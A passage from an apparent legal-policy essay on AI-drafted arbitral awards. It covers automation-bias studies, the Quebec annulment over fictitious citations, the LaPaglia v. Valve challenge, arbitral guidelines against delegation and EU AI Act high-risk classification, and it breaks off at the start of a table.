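Some arbitrators have a motive that judges don't have to follow a recommendation selectively. On many panels of three, each side appoints one arbitrator. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) used survey experiments with arbitration experts around the world to show that professional arbitrators tend to favour the party that appointed them. If such a panel received a machine's draft, the arbitrator appointed by the side it favoured might defend it while the other side's appointee looked for mistakes. That could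 improve the review, since one arbitrator would have a reason to read the exhibits. The AAA's AI Arbitrator uses a single arbitrator, whom the software selects, so it avoids this bias but has no arbitrator with a motive to attack the draft.

### Judges with a language model

The largest trial of a language model among working judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it. JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. The second group of 180 judges received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

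Judges who attended the lectures sent the chatbot about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 in the second group. Mehmood and colleagues also classified the prompts. Nearly 60 per cent asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, for example by asking the chatbot what the right decision was or having it write an order with little input.

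That last fifth is the closest match in the trial to an arbitrator receiving a draft award, and it covers few cases. A fifth of 212 prompts is about 42, over roughly 40 weeks. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, or more than 1,000 in that time. Even if each of those prompts concerned a different case, the typical judge handed over substantive work in only about 4 per cent of cases. A few heavy users could have done so far more often.

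The researchers did not measure how often judges adopted the chatbot's answer, so the trial provides no switching share. In a district where about a fifth of the judges had the chatbot and the lectures, the median share, courts resolved 6.3 per cent more cases. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise, which is some evidence that decisions did not get worse. The judges' opinions contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated, but they were not longer or harder to read than before.

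These measures would miss some of the harm deference can cause. The appeals went to other judges within the trial courts, and the researchers could not yet see how often higher courts would reverse the decisions. They judged the quality of the opinions with a GPT model that compared each judge's writing before and after the trial. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the model compared only the opinions, not the evidence behind them, so a well-written opinion that ignored a crucial document could still have scored highly.

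The increase in resolved cases is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have resolved about 30 per cent more cases while sending the chatbot only about five prompts a week. The researchers measured resolved cases by district and had only one year of data after the trial began, so later years may well show a smaller effect.

American federal judges seem to use AI mainly for tasks other than drafting rulings. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports on a Northwestern University survey of 112 of them, in which more than 60 per cent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work. According to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 30 per cent used AI for legal research, but only 1.8 per cent, or two judges, used it to draft documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions. Judge Xavier Rodriguez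 of Texas, who co-authored the survey, told Minnesota Lawyer that in areas of law he knows well he sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case. An arbitrator who receives an AI-led draft, by contrast, sees it before deciding.

*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes a language model used by courts in Shenzhen, China, that covers 85 steps of the court process in almost all civil and commercial cases. The paper lists over-reliance among the concerns about the system but doesn't measure it. The courts could supply the best data anywhere on how judges respond to a machine's drafts if they kept the drafts and let researchers compare them with the final judgments.

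### Checking a reasoned recommendation against the file

An experiment with law students comes closer to the reviewing arbitrator's task. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles. In these cases, a company that has bought old consumer debts sues a debtor, the debtor doesn't respond, and the company asks the court for judgment. Court staff must then check more than a dozen legal requirements from the papers alone, in an average of four minutes per case.

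The researchers first checked how well the court did this without AI. In a random sample of 92 cases in which a debt buyer had requested judgment, they found 6 with defects serious enough to bar it, such as a claim that was too old. The court had rejected none of the 6. An unopposed request for judgment resembles a draft award because someone else prepares the outcome and an official has to approve it. So people can approve a proposed outcome without checking it enough even when no machine wrote it, and four minutes for about 55 pages of documents is probably a large part of the reason.

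For the trial, Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds relevant pages in the file, extracts quotations and tables, and checks that they appear there. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the passages it used. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students who could see the assistant's recommendations did half of the reviews, and students who couldn't did the rest.

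Students using the assistant were correct more often, by about 5.3 percentage points on average across the requirements, and took 26 per cent less time. The table omits two requirements that every case in the sample satisfied.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date shown, claim not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
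| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Every later owner of the debt identified | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students with the assistant usually did slightly better than the assistant alone, so they can't have accepted everything it recommended. But these percentages don't show how often they followed it. In the first row, the students were right 88 per cent of the time and the assistant 87 per cent, so they could have agreed in anywhere from 75 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on how often they made the same mistakes.

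Worledge and colleagues therefore looked separately at the wrong recommendations. Students caught most of them, but on several requirements they accepted some in cases that students without the assistant had reviewed correctly. The gains from following correct recommendations outweighed these losses. When checking whether the sum requested matched the original claim, students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 defects, while students without it caught 11. When checking the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 defects, one fewer than students without it.

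This is the most encouraging evidence for AI-assisted review, but the task was easier than an arbitrator's would be. The assistant divided each case into small factual questions and linked every answer to a passage that a student could check in seconds. In the construction dispute, whether the site manager had authority to order extra work may depend on several emails and on how the firms behaved before. The links also lead only to passages that the program found, so checking them would not reveal a diary page it had missed.

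### What changes in arbitration

None of these studies tested arbitrators with a machine's draft, so what follows is inference. Some differences between courts and arbitration suggest that arbitrators would follow a draft more than judges would, while others suggest they would follow it less.

A draft award contains reasons, whereas a risk score is a number or category. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which a machine's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Explanations that people could check against evidence could have the opposite effect. A fluently argued draft is therefore likely to increase deference, although lawyers' experience in testing arguments ought to help them find mistakes in its reasons. Precise references to the exhibits should reduce deference somewhat.

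A flawed decision written by a language model can look sound. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced judges and members of Poland's appeal body for public procurement graded decisions that language models had written for the body's qualifying exam. The decisions named the wrong judicial panels and cited provisions that don't exist, yet the graders said of one that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They were marking an exam, so it was their job to look for faults. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes of this kind, but an arbitrator who has found nothing wrong in forty drafts may well read the next one less carefully.

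Experts should defer less to a machine's recommendation than non-experts do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. Nine found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no knowledge of the task and were paid to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the bias was much weaker in the other studies that did so. A construction arbitrator who reviews a construction dispute resembles those experts.

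Like the online workers, however, an arbitrator on a low fixed fee earns more per hour by finishing sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An arbitrator can approve a draft with one signature but may have to rewrite most of the award to reverse it, so a fixed fee should increase deference. In ordinary arbitration, many arbitrators charge by the hour and have the opposite incentive, because they are paid for the time they spend rewriting a draft.

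People in the same experiment also corrected fewer mistakes if they viewed AI favourably. Arbitrators who dislike AI are unlikely to join a panel whose job is to review AI-written drafts, so its members will probably trust AI more than arbitrators in general do. Judges in the Virginia study had no such choice, because the state introduced the score for all of them.

The way an institution describes the arbitrator's job may also affect how far arbitrators follow a recommendation. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* quotes the AAA's chief technology officer as saying that the concept is "to let the AI lead" and that the human's role is to "review and validate" its output. JudgeGPT's instructions instead describe it as an assistant that helps judges with their own work. Someone asked to validate a draft starts by assuming it is probably right and needs a reason to change it. That should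 make AAA arbitrators more deferential, although the AAA's rules let them rewrite the draft completely.

The effect of letting parties choose their arbitrator is harder to predict. An arbitrator is paid only when appointed, so she has a reason to protect her reputation for careful work, which could make her less deferential to the machine than a judge with a secure salary. But the parties see only the signed award. If the machine writes well, a careless arbitrator can also improve her reputation by delivering a polished award promptly. When an institution's software makes the appointment, the institution's opinion of her matters more than the parties', and the institution may value speed.

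Arbitrators probably defer more to a machine's recommendation because their awards can seldom be appealed. Unlike a trial judge, an arbitrator who signs a bad draft seldom risks a public reversal by a higher court. Some arbitrators may be more careful because they know nobody can correct their mistakes. But even they would seldom learn which drafts had been wrong, so they would have little chance to develop the skill of the bail judges who knew when to depart from the algorithm.

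Arbitrators are most likely to defer to a machine's draft when they work for a fixed fee on a short deadline, the draft is fluent, and they sit on a volunteer panel that sees such drafts constantly. AI-led arbitration on documents combines these conditions, so overrides are unlikely to be as frequent there as in the bail courts. The evidence gives much less reason to worry about an experienced arbitrator who is paid by the hour and uses a language model to find documents or improve her wording, because she has to form her own view of the case anyway.

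Institutions will have to test this themselves, since a party can't do so from one award. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that establishing automation bias usually takes several data points. An institution with a small panel would soon have enough. Suppose its arbitrators typically change the outcome in 8 of every 60 drafts, and one of them has changed it in only 1 of 60 similar cases. For any particular arbitrator, chance alone would produce a number that low only about once in 500 times. She might have good reasons for agreeing with the drafts, and the institution could find out by asking a colleague to decide a few of her cases again from the original papers, without seeing the drafts.

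## What an arbitrator may not hand over to a machine

An arbitrator who signs every draft a machine gives her may have broken a legal duty, and the losing party may be able to have her award annulled. The parties entrust their dispute to a particular person, who must decide it personally. Lawyers call this duty the arbitrator's personal mandate. Mondaq's *Who Wrote The Award?* describes an implicit bargain behind it, in which the parties accept a private decision because they expect the expertise and independent judgment of the person they chose.

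The duty has always allowed arbitrators to have help. They use databases, textbooks and assistants, and in large cases a tribunal secretary may summarise the submissions for them. Long before chatbots existed, losing parties complained that an assistant had done too much of the arbitrator's work.

### Help from a human assistant

In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) describes a South African arbitration in which he, as the arbitrator's assistant, wrote the whole first draft of the award. In 1999 he was finishing his legal training when the partner he worked for took on the arbitration of a commercial dispute. The arbitrator explained his views of the case and how the award should run, and Milo wrote a draft. The arbitrator then restructured it and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of Milo's role from the arbitrator's itemised bill and asked the courts to review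 the award, arguing that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to a clerk.

The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled for the arbitrator. It held that the parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction.

It helped the South African arbitrator that he had formed his views before anyone drafted anything and that the parties had agreed to the assistance. Neither may be true of an arbitrator who uses a machine. Suppose that in the construction dispute she reads the site diary, concludes that the manager ordered the extra work, and has a chatbot write up that conclusion. Her position is then much the same as his, apart from the parties' consent. If she instead uploads the exhibits and asks for an award, her position is different because the draft comes before she has formed her views, even if she later edits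 it just as heavily. Parties who opt into the AAA's AI Arbitrator agree to a machine's draft, but parties whose arbitrator privately uses a chatbot have not.

### The Quebec annulment

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had handed his work to AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

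Osman, a company that houses adults who need care, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019. Its first resident arrived in July 2022. Osman claimed about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for the time in between, saying it had beds available but was not paid for them. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Under the national agreement that governed the contracts, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, so on the authority's reading the time ran out at the start of February 2022. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years after that deadline. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten names. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as out of time a month later.

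Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They argued first that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing limitation periods and the period here was three years. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a court can't annul an award for a mistake of law. In any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a clause that gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim, so a careful lawyer could have reached the arbitrator's conclusion from real cases.

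The other ground was that the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to a generative AI tool. His legal analysis relied on an article, three court judgments and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four did not exist. The case numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated decisions. The nearest match for the arbitral award was a real labour tribunal decision about a 30-day limit set by statute, but the arbitrator had cited the award as an example of a limit set by contract. According to Mondaq's *Delegating To AI*, the parties had not raised any of these authorities, so he can't have copied them from a lawyer's brief.

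The judge gave several reasons why an arbitrator must write the award himself. Parties choose an arbitrator for his expertise, experience and availability, and are entitled to expect the decision to be his. Writing out the reasons also tests a first impression, as the Court of Appeal had observed. Arbitrators deliberate in secret so that the award reflects only their opinion. Finally, the public has to be able to trust the process.

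Arbitrators may still get help. The judge listed research assistants, clerks, translation, lawyers' notes and conversations with colleagues as acceptable, provided that the arbitrator stays responsible for the drafting. Gowling WLG reads the judgment to mean that an arbitrator may not let someone or something else take over the reasoning and writing.

The judgment mentions no testimony about how the arbitrator wrote the award. The health authority argued that without expert evidence the court should not conclude that he had used AI. The judge replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. Because every legal authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious, the judge inferred that he had delegated his authority and had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

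That inference is reasonable, but it would apply to two quite different arbitrators. One gives the file to a chatbot and signs what comes back. The other reads the 90-day clause, sees that the notice was years late, decides for himself in ten minutes that the claim fails, and asks a chatbot only to write up the reasons and add some authorities. On the judge's reasoning, the second arbitrator is also at fault, because he owed the parties his own reasons as well as his conclusion, and he never checked the ones the chatbot wrote. His approach is probably common, since judges in the Pakistani trial often seemed to want JudgeGPT only for the writing-up.

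### Why the breach was serious enough

Not every breach of procedure leads to annulment in Quebec. Once a court has found a significant breach, it weighs the nature of the breach in that arbitration, whether it undermines the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. Here the invented authorities were the only legal support for the arbitrator's analysis, and the judge thought the breach was likely to damage the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally. As for the effect on the award, he said a party could reasonably believe that a more thorough check would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

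The judge's finding about the effect on the award is the least convincing part of the judgment. He had just held that real case law supports such notice clauses, so an arbitrator who researched the law properly might well have dismissed the claim too. The court did hear some evidence the other way, that another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue. In substance, the judge asked whether a proper review *could* have changed the result, which is much easier to show than whether it *would* have.

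He also said that an award is not void merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator drafted it with AI. The answer might be different if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. He left open what would happen in an ordinary appeal, where a court might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. An award can occasionally fail under narrow review when it would survive broad review, because a court that may not examine the merits can't uphold the award by finding better authorities for it.

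The judge annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. There is no public sign of an appeal. Osman has not won its money, and the new arbitrator may also find that the notice was late.

BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) describes the decision as broadening the procedural ground for annulment to cover the use of AI. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already held in 2010 that a breach of arbitral procedure can happen during an arbitrator's deliberations as well as at the hearing. Still, the ruling comes from a trial court and rests on unusually clear facts, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

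### The same ground in the treaties

Courts elsewhere could reach the same result under existing rules. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* cites Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, which lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the "arbitral procedure was not in accordance with the agreement of the parties". Article 34(2)(a)(iv) of the UNCITRAL Model Law is the corresponding ground for setting an award aside. Neither provision mentions AI, but the argument is that parties who agreed to have a named person decide their case did not get that if a machine supplied the essential reasoning.

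Courts differ on how serious the breach must be. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that most courts applying the Convention require either a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. Some ask whether the defect caused one party substantial injustice, while others require the party resisting enforcement to show that the outcome would have been different. The drafting history of the Model Law suggests that a court may set an award aside however minor the defect, but in practice courts generally look for a fairly serious one.

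These standards could produce different results in the construction dispute. Suppose the machine drafted an award of 20,000 dollars that missed the diary page, and the arbitrator signed it without opening the exhibits. A court that asks how serious the breach was could annul the award because no human had weighed the evidence. A court that annuls only if the outcome would have been different would have to decide whether the diary page proves the subcontractor's case, which is very close to reviewing the merits, and it is not supposed to do that. Under the Quebec judge's approach, the subcontractor would only have to show that an arbitrator who had read the page might reasonably have reconsidered.

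Because this ground depends on what the parties agreed, their agreement can also protect a machine's draft from challenge. If they agreed that software would write the draft and a human would review it, the drafting follows the agreed procedure. The breach would then be a failure to review, and the losing party would have to prove that the arbitrator hadn't reviewed the draft.

### What the guidelines forbid

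Several arbitral bodies have issued guidance on AI. All the texts Mondaq compares forbid arbitrators to delegate the decision, though in different words. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines for judges, which Judge Sheehan cited, set a similar rule.

| Text | Rule on delegation |
|---|---|
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) | Arbitrators "should not relinquish their decision-making powers to AI" |
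| AAA-ICDR | Arbitrators must not delegate their reasoned judgment and must keep authority over their own evaluation |
| Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) | Arbitrators must keep full authority over the decision-making process |
| SCC Arbitration Institute, Stockholm | AI cannot replace the decision-making process, and arbitrators may not delegate the decision to it |
| Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center (SVAMC) | An arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their personal mandate to any AI tool" |
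| Canadian Judicial Council | No judge may delegate decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program |

An arbitrator who lets a chatbot choose the winner breaks every one of these rules. The rules differ more on the work that comes before the decision. Suppose the arbitrator asks a chatbot whether the site manager ordered the extra work, reads its answer, and only then opens the exhibits. She agrees with the chatbot's answer and writes the award herself. She has kept full authority, so she has probably complied with the VIAC text. The SVAMC guidelines are harder to satisfy, because they also require that AI not replace the arbitrator's independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence. She did her analysis after seeing the chatbot's answer, and research on anchoring gives good reason to doubt that her analysis was independent.

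The CIArb guideline goes further still. According to Mondaq's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence For Its View On Legal Issues?*, it advises tribunals not to delegate legal analysis, research or the interpretation of facts and law to AI where this could influence their decisions. This probably means that arbitrators shouldn't rely on a machine's research without doing some of their own. Read literally, the advice would rule out nearly all research with AI, since research is meant to influence decisions, yet the guideline also accepts that AI can improve the quality of decisions and tells arbitrators to verify its output.

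The Mondaq article suggests looking at the question the arbitrator types, since asking for authorities on limitation clauses is research, while asking which party has the stronger argument is adjudication. An arbitrator with a tentative view may also ask for arguments against it, as long as she assesses them herself. This test is practical because she can apply it before she types anything, and it discourages the questions most likely to anchor her. But it is incomplete, because a program that finds five authorities for the contractor and overlooks three for the subcontractor has influenced the case without giving an opinion on who should win.

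Guidelines of this kind are not binding by themselves. Daily Jus (2025) described the CIArb text as non-binding and reported that, as of October 2025, the International Chamber of Commerce and the arbitration centres in London and Singapore, among others, had no binding rules on AI. Some may have adopted rules since. Parties can still make guidelines binding by writing them into their arbitration agreement. If they include the SVAMC guidelines, for example, the ban on delegation becomes part of the agreed procedure, and the losing party has a much clearer case under the Convention or the Model Law if the arbitrator ignores it.

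### Proving delegation when nothing is invented

The Quebec arbitrator left evidence that anyone with access to a legal database could check. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when nothing so glaring has gone wrong. An American case filed a year before the Quebec judgment shows how weak the evidence can be.

John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, claimed that Valve, the company that runs the online game shop Steam, had overcharged him by breaking competition law. An AAA arbitrator heard his claim with those of 22 other customers and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award, partly because he believed the arbitrator had used AI to decide the case. His lawyer's court filing, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, relied on these points:

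- The award stated, without a source, that the gaming platform Roblox was succeeding with horror content. According to the petition, this was false and nobody had raised it in the arbitration.
- It also mentioned a partnership between Sony and Microsoft that, the petition claimed, was nowhere in the record.
- It did not address LaPaglia's separate claim about a defective game.
- The arbitrator had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos.
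- He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year.
- A law clerk asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI had probably written it.

ChatGPT's opinion is almost worthless as evidence, because it could not know how the arbitrator worked. The speed of the award also proves little. Rereading the full 2,000-page transcript of the ten-day hearing at two minutes a page would take about 67 hours, or four and a half hours a day for 15 days, and the arbitrator had already heard the evidence in person. The unsourced facts are better evidence that something went wrong. But a tired person working without AI might also add a half-remembered news story to an award or overlook a claim.

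The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces Valve's reply. Valve said the only purported evidence was ChatGPT's view of one paragraph, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had fabricated. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia judgment, but according to the blog, the words seem to come from a later note summarising other cases.

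In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2025), the judge never considered the AI claim. She dismissed the petition in December 2025 because she had no jurisdiction. The U.S. arbitration statute doesn't by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over a request to annul an award. The request itself must raise a question of federal law, or the parties must come from different states and have more than 75,000 dollars at stake. LaPaglia's competition claims were partly federal, but the court could look only at his request to annul the award, not at the dispute behind it. The award was for zero dollars, and he had sought at most 9,800.16 dollars in damages. He could still go to state court, but Valve said that a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025.

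A party challenging an award has to show that the arbitrator adopted the machine's answer instead of reaching her own, so LaPaglia would have needed more than good evidence that a machine wrote the text. The South African award survived even though a clerk wrote the first draft. Analysis of the wording cannot establish who decided the case, because an arbitrator might weigh every exhibit and then let a chatbot write the prose, or adopt a chatbot's decision and rewrite each sentence in her own style.

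Better software will make this harder to detect. A tool that checked every citation against a database would have removed the false citations from the Quebec award without making the arbitrator think any harder about the case. The losing party would have received an award with real authorities and a defensible result, and would have had very little reason to suspect anything.

Records of how the arbitrator worked would be more useful than the award itself for checking whether she did the work herself. In South Africa, the clerk's draft came to light through the arbitrator's bill. If an arbitrator who charges by the hour bills three hours for a 2,000-page file, the parties have reason to ask whether she read it all, but an arbitrator on a fixed fee may send no breakdown. A platform could log which exhibits she opened and when, though the log would show only that a page had been on her screen.

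The secrecy of deliberations makes such records difficult to obtain. Judge Sheehan treated secrecy as a reason against delegation, because it ensures that the award is the arbitrator's own opinion. But secrecy also protects an arbitrator who has formed no opinion of her own from questions about how she reached the award. For instance, parties to the AAA's AI-led arbitrations cannot call the arbitrator as a witness or see the draft. Daily Jus reports that the CIArb approach calls for transparency and record-keeping when AI plays a part in an arbitrator's reasoning, but those records would help a losing party only if a court could see them.

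### Can the parties agree to be bound by a machine?

The problem of proof would disappear if the parties openly agreed that a machine would decide, since nobody would then have to show that a human had done so. The argument for letting them make that choice runs as follows:

1. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' consent.
2. Parties who understand how a program works and how often it is wrong can consent to its decision as validly as they can to a person's.
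3. A human court can still annul the result if the procedure goes badly wrong.
4. The law should therefore enforce a machine's decision that the parties agreed to accept.

The argument from consent has support in the case law. Much of the Quebec judgment rests on the parties' right to choose who decides, and that right supports letting a program decide if they chose one. A program that the parties appointed also would not breach the secrecy of the deliberations, because it is not an outsider to them. The South African court also accepted a wider role for the assistant because the parties had agreed to it.

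But consent doesn't answer the judge's other concerns. Writing reasons can make a human arbitrator notice a mistake, whereas the reasons a language model writes don't reliably show how it arrived at its answer. Two parties also can't waive public confidence in arbitration on everyone else's behalf. And consent gives an award only part of its force. Courts enforce awards made in other countries, almost without looking at the merits, because legislation and treaties require it, and a state may reasonably attach conditions to that privilege.

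Even if a machine's decision isn't treated as an award, the parties may still have a remedy. Two firms can settle a dispute at whatever figure they like, and blind bidding already lets a formula choose the figure. If they promise to pay what a program decides, the winner could sue on that promise as an ordinary contract. The winner wouldn't have the easy enforcement abroad that the New York Convention provides, and the loser could raise the ordinary defences to a contract claim. That may be fair when no human has looked at the evidence.

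Some arbitration laws require the arbitrator to be a natural person. Where such a law applies, the parties can't agree otherwise, although a legislature could change it. Even where there is no explicit rule, arbitrators are expected to sign the award under the Model Law, which a program can't do in any meaningful sense. Parties might try to get around this by appointing a human who promises to sign whatever the machine produces, but that would meet the formal requirement while defeating its purpose. The South African ruling offers little support for such an arrangement, since the help it approved was under the arbitrator's direction.

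Advance consent is weakest in standard-form contracts, which also undermine the claim that consent can be informed. LaPaglia's arbitration clause was part of the agreement that Steam's customers accept, and it promised "a neutral arbitrator" and a statement of reasons. If Valve replaced those words with the name of a program, few customers would notice, and fewer would know the error rate they were accepting. Errors would also fall harder on individual customers than on the company. Suppose a company has 1,000 disputes, each over 3,000 dollars, and a program wrongly decides 100 of them, half in the company's favour. The company loses 150,000 dollars on 50 disputes and gains the same amount on the other 50, while each of the 50 customers who wrongly lost is 3,000 dollars worse off.

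Defenders of machine decisions can fairly reply that people also give up their right to go to court without knowing how often human arbitrators are wrong, because nobody publishes that figure. Software could improve on this, since an independent tester could run it on decided cases and report the results before anyone agreed to use it. But the results would support only the program tested, and an update could make them out of date. A flaw in a widely used program would also affect every case it decided, which could be many more than a careless arbitrator hears.

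The promise of review by a human court offers the least protection. The Quebec judgment repeats the rule that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award will stand. A subcontractor that lost because a program overlooked the diary page would probably have a weaker claim to annulment than one whose human arbitrator overlooked it. The Quebec challenge succeeded because the arbitrator had handed his decision to a machine. To the extent that parties agree to let a machine decide, they give up that complaint in advance and leave a court less to review.

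Parties can fix some of this by contract if they adopt a right of appeal like the one in the commodity trades, so that whoever loses before a machine can get a fresh hearing by a person. The consent argument is persuasive when two firms with their own lawyers choose a tested program after the dispute has arisen and keep that right. But very little of what makes an arbitrator's power legitimate is present when a consumer's only consent was a click years earlier and there is no human to appeal to.

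## How European and UK law separate assistance from decision

Courts have judged awards by what the arbitrator did and how much she left to somebody or something else. The EU's AI Act instead classifies software by its purpose. A tool that drafts awards comes under the Act's strict rules whether the arbitrator rewrites every draft or signs them all unread. Under data protection law in the EU and Britain, the person's role does matter, because the main rule on automated decisions stops applying once a person has really made the decision.

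### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's 2024 AI Act allows high-risk systems but requires their developers, whom it calls providers, to meet standards on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, as well as systems for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution".

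Point 8(a) doesn't distinguish between binding and non-binding procedures. That distinction comes from Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. According to the recital, tools for ADR bodies should be high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings produces "legal effects for the parties". A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the EU's Court of Justice could still read point 8(a) more widely.

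The recital also states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". That sentence concerns judges, and a recital can't prohibit anything by itself. If two firms agreed to let a program decide their dispute, point 8(a) wouldn't forbid it, but the program would be high-risk and its provider would have to comply with the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, contain most of the detail on how to apply these provisions. They state that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, Secure Privacy expects regulators to start from them anyway and reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. According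 to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it had not done so by 20 November.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk rules on Annex III systems. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private institution could therefore keep using a drafting tool from 2026 without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the provider significantly changes its design. But few providers will want to keep a 2026 language model for long, and replacing it might count as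 a significant change.

### Why adding a human makes no difference

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states in its chapter on Annex III that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose puts it on that annex's list of high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible, so they can't also use it to leave the category. The AAA's AI Arbitrator and ADR Chambers' aiADR would both be high-risk if offered in the EU, even though the AAA's human arbitrator seems to have a larger role than aiADR's reviewer.

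A provider can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs. Suppose one program summarises the evidence, another lists and analyses the issues, and a third writes the award. The Commission would treat them as one system if their joint output materially influenced the decision, and the summariser would lose any exemption it could have claimed alone. This partly addresses Binns and Veale's concern that an early automated step can rule out some results before a human sees the case.

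Whether a tool is high-risk depends partly on who it is for. The Commission excludes tools for litigants and their lawyers from point 8(a). The same should be true in arbitration, since Recital 61 refers to tools for ADR bodies. The AAA's Resolution Simulator, which one party uses to test its own case, would then not be high-risk, although it uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator.

A general chatbot that an arbitrator uses privately, as the Quebec arbitrator apparently did, is harder to classify. A developer that didn't intend its chatbot for arbitrators hasn't put a high-risk system on the market. But it can't rely on a restriction in its terms of use if its marketing promotes high-risk uses, as Legal 500 points out. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. Read strictly, this could make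 an arbitrator responsible for documenting and testing a chatbot whose workings she can't examine. A regulator is unlikely to pursue her for one award, but an institution that encouraged all its arbitrators to draft awards with a chatbot would be taking a bigger risk.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does one of four limited kinds of work. The provider assesses this itself but must document the assessment and register the system. The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that they could cover less than many providers expect. The Commission's examples mostly concern courts, visa offices and benefits agencies, so the table adapts them to arbitration.

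| Exemption | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
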